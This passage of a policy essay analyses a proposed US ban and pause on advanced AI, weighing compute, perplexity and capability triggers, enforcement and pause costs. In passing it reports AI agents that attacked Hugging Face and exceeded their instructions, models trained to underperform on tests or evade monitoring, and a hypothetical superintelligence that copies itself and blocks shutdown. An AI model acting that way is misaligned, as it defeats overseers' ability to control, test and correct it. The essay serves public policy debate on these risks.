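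The rule on AI research is more open to argument than Reason suggests. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but argues that current models plainly "automate" research. That depends on whether "automate" refers to the whole process or to parts of it. Models write most of the code at leading companies, while people still choose much of what to work on. If automating one part is enough, the bill would also cover much weaker coding assistants, but if a system has to automate everything, the bill may not yet cover any model.

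Some of the other characteristics could also cover harmless systems unless the bill narrows them. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. A model that explains how a uranium bomb works may help a student no more than an encyclopedia would, while one that fixes a specific flaw in someone's bomb design gives real help. An AI agent that saves a note about how to do a task better next time has arguably modified its own functions.

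It is also somewhat unclear how strict the sponsors meant to be. Their section-by-section summary presents self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, according to Stan, which sounds milder than a prohibition. But Casar himself pointed reporters to the ban on systems with precursor characteristics.

The rule covers possession, which makes it much stricter than a pause that lets companies keep selling their old models. A company might have to withdraw an existing model, or even delete it, because keeping a copy would be illegal. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies may get a chance to fix a model first. But researchers don't know how to reliably remove an ability such as deception, and a model that can't find security flaws would be less useful to the people who repair them.

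### The pause and the new department

The pause on advanced AI would start immediately. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. Unlike the ban, the pause would apply only to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in the 2025 Senate bill reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

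The end condition is clearer than anything in Ansari's post, but it could take a long time to meet. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, mostly by combining existing agencies. The AI department, by contrast, would have to hire scarce specialists, many of whom could earn far more at the companies they would regulate, and then write rules for an industry that has never needed permission to release a product. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition for ending the pause, because large agencies always have vacancies. A president who left senior posts empty could prolong the pause for years, even unintentionally.

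Until the new department opened, the Justice Department would presumably have to enforce the pause without a specialist regulator to tell it what each company was training.

Once the rules were in place, an advanced model would probably go through these steps:

1. The company gets a charter, a federal permit to build or sell advanced AI.
2. It submits a plan to the department before it starts developing the model.
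3. The department monitors the model for dangerous capabilities throughout its life and supervises their removal.
4. The department decides whether the public may use the model.

This is closer to how the government approves drugs than to the FRONTIER Act, under which a company can release a model without prior approval. The department would also have a board of AI experts to give it independent scientific advice, but the board apparently could not overrule the department.

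The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built, a task no regulator has ever had. Destroying an ordinary model means deleting every copy of its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. This would be much harder if a superintelligence had already copied itself to computers that nobody knew about.

The precursor rule also conflicts with the charter system. A charter would let a company build advanced AI under supervision, but a system with any precursor characteristic would be illegal even for a chartered company. If the strongest models all have at least one, the department could not approve any of them. Chartered companies could still build large models for narrower purposes, such as predicting how proteins fold, but the temporary pause might become a permanent ban on general-purpose models as capable as those on sale today.

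The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, using export controls and coordination with allies. The department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic ban would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

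### Penalties

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. ABC News reported that this maximum would apply "in some cases", so lesser violations may carry shorter sentences. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to operate. The penalties would also cover attempts to get around the ban or the pause.

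Sanders and Casar say the Ban Act's proposed maximum sentence of 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That is true of one federal crime, helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons program. But under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authorization faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life.

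The main nuclear offense requires a person to act knowingly, but the Ban Act is stricter on this point. Its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. In criminal law, people are usually reckless when they know of a serious risk and ignore it without a good reason. Suppose a colleague tells an engineer that the next training run could produce a model able to speed up AI research, and the engineer goes ahead without testing for it. The engineer could be guilty even without wanting that result.

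### Objections to the drafting

Reason's general objection is that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, whether or not they had done any harm. The sponsors argue that a ban would be useless if it applied only after a superintelligent system had caused a disaster. Many laws apply before any harm is done, so the objection is weak as a matter of principle. A factory owner can break safety rules without anyone getting hurt, and owning an atomic bomb is illegal even if it is never used.

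The objection is stronger as a complaint about wording. Constitutional due process requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. The clause made judges imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that laws about risk are generally acceptable when they apply to what someone actually did.

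The Ban Act would apply to actual systems, which should help it survive a challenge. But "could lead to" sets no probability threshold or time limit. If the six characteristics are a complete list, developers at least know what to test for. If they are only examples, almost any advance could qualify, since better memory or cheaper training could eventually lead to superintelligence.

Punishing reckless violations makes the ban's vagueness more serious, because an engineer could go to prison over a risk that experts disagree about. But a law that punished only intentional violations might apply to almost nobody. Companies often discover what a model can do after training it, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Congress could keep the recklessness standard for companies and require proof of knowledge to imprison individuals.

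Congress could fix several of the other problems fairly easily. It could specify which people a model has to outperform, define each precursor with a test, and exempt models whose dangerous abilities the department considers adequately controlled. It could also let the department update the definitions. Similarly, the 2025 Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose changes to its definition of advanced AI, subject to Congress's approval. The drawback is that companies would have a reason to lobby for every exemption.

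Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have doubts about the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse the ban and said "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Roll Call did not quote him on what he would prefer. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so he may have been more worried about the United States acting alone than about any particular definition.

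Casar answers people who prefer voluntary limits by saying that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show whether these rules are the right ones, since a company can want clear definitions without wanting to regulate itself.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill despite its breadth. ABC News reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought the technology could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Someone with that view would much prefer a law that accidentally bans some useful models to one that misses a dangerous system.

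### A shorter bill

By November, Casar was considering a smaller version. He wrote "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans, Reason reported.

A bill on recursive self-improvement alone would avoid arguments about poker programs and about what counts as superintelligence. It would also be closer to what Anthropic and others had warned about in the summer. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A narrow bill would have to specify how much of the work on a new model people must still do.

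## How could a law decide which AI systems to pause?

A law could select AI systems by the amount of computation used to train them, their performance in tests, the data centers and chips behind them, or the company that builds them. Ansari called for a pause on "advanced" AI without choosing among these criteria. Computation is the easiest to check before a model exists, but it has become a poor predictor of what the model can do. A sensible law would probably use computation to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which to pause.

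In November 2026 OpenAI suggested another yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| Trigger | What a regulator would measure | Who could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Arithmetic operations during training | Cloud providers and inspectors | Better methods need fewer operations |
| Dangerous capabilities | Results on tests of hacking, biology or AI research | Evaluators with full access to the model | The model must already exist, and tests can miss abilities |
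| Data centers or chips | Power capacity or number of chips | Utilities, chip sellers and inspectors | The same chips also do harmless work |
| Developer license | A company's size, spending and safety practices | Financial and safety auditors | A small company may build a strong model |
| Perplexity | Success at predicting unseen text | Auditors with access to the model before its later training | Later training can add a lot of ability |

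### Compute thresholds

The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and the Ban Act's is 10²⁵. Engineers can work out a model's total from how many chips a company uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its software achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would reach the Ban Act's threshold in about two weeks and the FRONTIER Act's in about 145 days.

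The company can do this calculation in advance, so it knows whether a planned model would be legal. A regulator can check the answer against chip purchases, electricity bills and the records of whoever owns the computers.

Developers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. If training efficiency improves k-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / kⁿ after n years. The research group Epoch AI separates gains in efficiency from the effect of using more computation by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with data on how much computation each model took. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes k roughly 3. The paper's data ended in 2023 and efficiency may be improving faster now, so the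 table also includes a hypothetical k of 10.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed if k = 3 | Operations needed if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

The Ban Act's lower threshold would keep covering systems as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation systems for about two years if k is 3, but for only one year if k is 10.

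Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This cost is in money, such as the price of getting a science question answered, so cheaper chips can contribute to the decline even if the number of training operations stays the same. The 13-fold figure is therefore not an estimate of k.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some strong models. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His statement doesn't rule out that the strongest Claude models used more, as a commenter pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,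 2026), a LessWrong thread.

California's AI safety law did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold, so it might not have covered the attack either.

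Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Congress could also let a regulator lower the threshold every year. With k at 3, the regulator would have to cut it by two-thirds annually to keep covering the same capability, and the law would gradually reach universities and small companies.

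### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training reinforces whatever worked.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger without improving pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in mathematics and programming. The best models'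 scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to these methods, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

A law that counted only pretraining would miss all of this. The FRONTIER Act counts both stages, which helps, but two models with the same total can still differ greatly in ability depending on how their developers divided that total between the stages.

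Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training to answer questions. A user can run a model for longer on each question, or run many copies and pick the best result. Giving a reasoning model 100 times as much computation when it answers can raise its score on a difficult high school mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. A model could therefore be legal when its developer finished training it, then become much more capable when a rich customer used it. Evaluators could test each model with as much computation as its wealthiest likely user could afford.

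### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger would pause a model because of what it can do, even if its developer used little computation. For instance, a law could pause any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without help.

One drawback is that evaluators can't test a model until it exists. By the time they find a dangerous ability, somebody could already have stolen the model, or the company could have started using it internally. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring tests at several points during training and using a compute threshold to decide which companies have to run them.

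A poor result is also weak evidence that a model is harmless. The evaluators may have given it the wrong tools, or its developer may have trained it to do badly on the test. Good tests are becoming harder to write, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models can now finish some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To find such a model's limits, evaluators need even longer tasks and must pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

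Regulators would also need to see evidence that companies prefer to keep secret. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Congress could give a regulator the right to see everything, but a company would surely challenge a pause based on ambiguous evidence, and outsiders would have trouble judging who was right.

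### Data centers, chips and licenses

Data centers are much easier to find than training runs. Senator Bernie Sanders's March bill to halt data center construction would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and withhold future permits from violators, according to the text from his office. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each site's energy and water use, noise and jobs. The reports would not have to include which models a company trains at a site, so they would be of little use in enforcing a pause on training.

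A power limit alone would also be too loose. If each chip in the earlier example needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site just under the bill's 20-megawatt threshold could hold about 14,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. The bill partly avoids this problem by also covering smaller sites that companies use for AI "at scale", though it doesn't define that phrase.

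Counting chips is more precise than measuring electricity, and sellers know who bought them. But a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an existing one for its customers. A limit on chips would restrict both, unless inspectors could see how the company was using them.

Licensing would apply to companies instead of models. A developer above a certain size would need a federal license to train new models, and a pause would suspend that permission. Auditors can check a company's revenue and spending more easily than a model's intelligence, and a license could cover every stage of training as well as research that never leads to a product. The FRONTIER Act already sorts developers partly by revenue and spending, although it doesn't require a license.

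A small company with a clever method could still build a dangerous model without needing a license. A large company could try to qualify as small by splitting into subsidiaries, so the law would have to count companies under common control as one, as the March bill does for data centers. Licensing could also protect existing leaders if new competitors couldn't afford to meet its conditions. Suspending a company's license could stop work on harmless systems, such as weather models, unless Congress exempted them.

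### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The policy writer Anton Leicht complained on November 18 that nobody knew what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice, and warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if no one worked out a good one.

Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity and other measurements to track the pace and agree on limits. No company would cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They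 suggested using Pachocki's measurements. This would be an agreement among companies, but Congress could put the same kind of limit into law.

To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model some text it has not seen before and ask it to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word. They record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

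perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 3.16, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, for a perplexity of 1.62, where 1 is a perfect score.

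OpenAI reports log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average before taking the exponential. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The last column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
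| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Small differences in the number can therefore matter a lot. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

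The advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it would still apply when developers find more efficient pretraining methods, which lower perplexity even if the number of operations does not change.

A perplexity limit would need a shared test, though. OpenAI used its own private code for these measurements, and companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could create a common dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that a score doesn't translate directly into a list of dangers, so a regulator could set the limit at 0.70 without knowing what a model at 0.69 could do.

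### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- **Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.
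- **Companies could cheat cheaply.** A developer could change its training so that the model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same.
- **A limit could encourage riskier training.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

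Larsen and his colleagues give an example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z would still be useful, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the company's training code and data. They might also have to retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

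In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A limit would also give companies more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, so its real effect could be smaller.

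Larsen and his colleagues still support a limit, because slowing some progress is better than slowing none and the companies could improve the standard later. Kaplan's third objection is the best answer to them, since a limit could slow companies down and still do harm if it pushed them toward more dangerous methods. Nobody has tried such a limit, so it is hard to know how large that effect would be. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica also thinks monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

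### Existing models, open weights and research

A pause on training would normally leave existing models on the market, but a company could retrain a released model every month and eventually make it much stronger without starting a new one. Congress could prevent this by counting all later training toward the threshold, with an exception for repairs that make a model safer.

A pause would have less effect on models with open weights, which anyone can download. People could keep running their copies and training them further, and no regulator could find every copy. The government could still stop American companies from publishing the weights of new models.

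Research inside companies may be the largest gap. During a pause on large training runs, scientists could keep testing new methods in small experiments. Using those methods as soon as the pause ended could cause a sudden jump in capability, and someone could steal or leak them in the meantime. Larsen and his colleagues call this accumulation of methods an overhang, and they would therefore limit research on better training methods as well.

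Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting how much computation a company uses to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They exclude some safety research so that the limit doesn't restrict it, although counting everything an AI company does would be simplest.

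Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computation, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. A regulator could require the same figures from every large developer. But a company could still describe a project as safety research when it also makes models more capable, so inspectors would need to understand the work itself.

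### Enforcing a pause inside the United States

At first, a regulator would need to watch only a few companies. It could make them register large training runs in advance and make cloud providers report any customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors could then compare those reports with chip records and electricity use. A company might try to avoid detection by splitting one run among several providers, so the regulator would need to combine their records. The law would also need to protect employees who report violations, since the regulator is more likely to learn what a run is for from an engineer than from electricity records. If a company refused to stop, the government could seek a court order.

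This is far from the surveillance state that Max Hodak predicted, at least for the first few years. But the regulator's work would grow as training became more efficient. If k is 3, a capability that takes 20,000 chips and 145 days to train today would take about 40 of the same chips and 100 days after six years. If k is 10, that would happen after about three years. Many universities and ordinary businesses could afford that many chips, and a regulator would have to monitor all of these organizations or accept that some could build what it had stopped OpenAI from building.

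## Would a pause make AI safer, and what would it cost?

Even a pause that the government could enforce would make AI safer only if researchers used the extra time to learn more about controlling AI before companies built stronger systems. A pause would also delay new medicines, slow science and weaken economic growth, and AI's abilities might jump suddenly when it ended. In the few mathematical models of the question, some delay is worthwhile when the danger is high, but this result depends on guesses about how quickly safety research reduces that danger. A permanent ban is harder to justify because it would give up the benefits of stronger AI for good.

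### The case for a pause

AI companies train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Supporters of a pause argue that models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that this is tolerable only while mistakes stay small. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but people might not get a second chance if a system more capable than its makers hid copies of itself and blocked attempts to shut it down. A pause would give researchers time to find better methods of control, and governments time to set up a regulator, before companies took that risk.

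Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. In 2024 he, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers warned in *Science* that safety research was lagging, and estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They wanted governments to be ready to halt development if models showed worrying abilities, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

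When Sanders announced the Ban Act, he said that AI companies' leaders acknowledge they don't fully understand the technology, and that it is therefore irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Later that month, he told reporters he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, Roll Call reported. In the release from Sanders's office, Casar complained that the most advanced AI is less regulated than "the average food truck".

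Some people who build or test AI say much the same. In September, Common Dreams quoted Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but carry on, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would build it anyway. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that he expected superintelligence in about two to three years. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

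Irving's point is a better argument for a pause than any single estimate of extinction risk. Its premise is that companies should have good reasons to expect success before they take an irreversible step, so it holds even without knowing that their plans will fail.

Supporters disagree widely about how much time they need. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, while the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

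### How strong is the evidence of danger?

The best recent measurements concern hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately built way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

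GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the conditions favored the model, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

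In other tests, the security company Irregular asked models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level that includes attacking many well-defended real systems without human help.

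These results show that models' abilities can change greatly within months, which supports the claim that regulators need more time. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because the evaluators told the models to break in. The models that went beyond their instructions this summer are more relevant to that fear. A pause would not remove these hacking skills, since the models already exist. But it would give defenders time to catch up before the next advance, and they could use the same models to find and repair flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

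Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction in a similar way, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, and 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those invited. Their median estimates for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power were 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted more safety research. The survey is now three years old, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. But the survey does show that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few famous pessimists.

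### What would people lose?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the Ban Act "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said these benefits were already tangible, while many of the worst risks remained speculative. He wanted safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside developing stronger models, with more support from Congress (ITIF (2026)). He also warned that a ban would help China.

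Castro is right that people already benefit from AI. For example, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

An ordinary pause would let people keep using existing models, so its cost would be the extra value of the better models that companies would otherwise have built. Studies of current products cannot measure that value. Some growth would continue during a pause because businesses are still learning to use the models they have. The Ban Act could cost more if it forced companies to withdraw current models.

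Supporters of a pause have a good answer to the objection that the danger is speculative. If the worst outcome is irreversible, proof of the danger might come too late to act on. But the same reasoning could justify stopping almost any powerful technology, so supporters still need to show that the danger is plausible. The summer's incidents and the expert survey provide some evidence that it is.

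The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more radical argument about the harm a pause could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse aging. If it stopped all those deaths immediately, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. That is an upper limit, since new treatments would take time to reach everyone. Bostrom expects even AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because medicines must go through long clinical trials.

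### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom built a model to find the launch date that gives people alive today the longest average remaining lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if it went well. Waiting lets safety research reduce the chance that everyone dies at launch, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best delay in years is:

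t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The rate r measures how fast the risk falls. If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
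|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The delay is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly. A risk that began at 50% would still be about 19% when the formula's 9.4-year delay ended. Few governments would knowingly accept that large a chance of killing everyone.

Such odds are acceptable under the formula because it includes only people who are alive now and gives the 1,400th year of a life the same weight as the 40th. The delays become longer when Bostrom gives less weight to the distant future or to extra years in an already long life. Including future generations could lengthen them much more. Bostrom has shown in earlier work that even a very long delay can then be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

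Unlike Ansari, Bostrom would develop the technology quickly and stop for months or a few years just before deploying it, when researchers could study the real system. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom replied that the paper amounted to a case for accelerating AI, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### What would companies do during the pause?

A year without training stronger models won't necessarily be spent on safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled how much this matters. His scenario begins when AI can do all of software engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything 18 months later, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it along the way.

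Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386, or 75%. If companies instead pause for 12 months at the start and keep safety research at its usual 5% of their computing power, H falls to about 0.511, or 40%. What they learn during the pause multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, while running the existing model for another year adds 0.018.

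His formula gives these results for different uses of the same 12 months, if development then resumes at its old pace:

| What happens during the pause | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 76% |
| All computing power goes to customers | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 40% |
| Computing power from capability research moves to safety | 15% |

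A pause could therefore be slightly harmful or extremely useful, depending on what companies do during it. If Congress wants the benefit, it should probably require companies to spend some of the freed computing power on safety.

Gan's scenario can't show that a pause would work, because its most important numbers, including the 75% and the 40%, are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan used the 40% to work out how productive safety research must be, but nobody has measured that productivity. If the researchers' median of 5 to 10% is right, a pause also has far less risk to remove, while much of the downside of waiting stays the same.

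Gan also estimated what customers would lose. In his strictest plan, companies would spend a year working only on safety, then develop stronger models while still giving all their spare computing power to safety. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. That plan would leave an 8% risk even if safety research were about 30% less productive than Gan's main estimate. If research were as productive as he estimates, a plan with 7.5 months of learning could meet the same limit on monthly risk, and customers would lose only 4.1% of that value.

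### Do researchers need stronger models first?

Castro wants safety work to advance alongside AI's abilities, and Bostrom explains why that might be necessary. Researchers can't fully test a system that nobody has built. Once it exists, they can study how it fails and use it to speed up their work, so he expects a "safety windfall" at that point. Pausing too early would waste time, and people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

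The best reply is Amodei's argument that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, unlike those of 2023. Researchers can also study today's models throughout a pause if the law lets companies keep them, but the Ban Act might not. For instance, if it outlawed possession of models that can deceive people, safety researchers could lose the models they most need to study.

Gan tested the argument for waiting. In his main scenario, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is at the start. He then assumed that safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Under those assumptions, the best time to begin was the ninth month, but the risk was only slightly higher with an immediate pause, at 30% instead of 27%. A pause that began after about 16 months, with ordinary safety research, would increase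 the danger because an already dangerous model would be running throughout.

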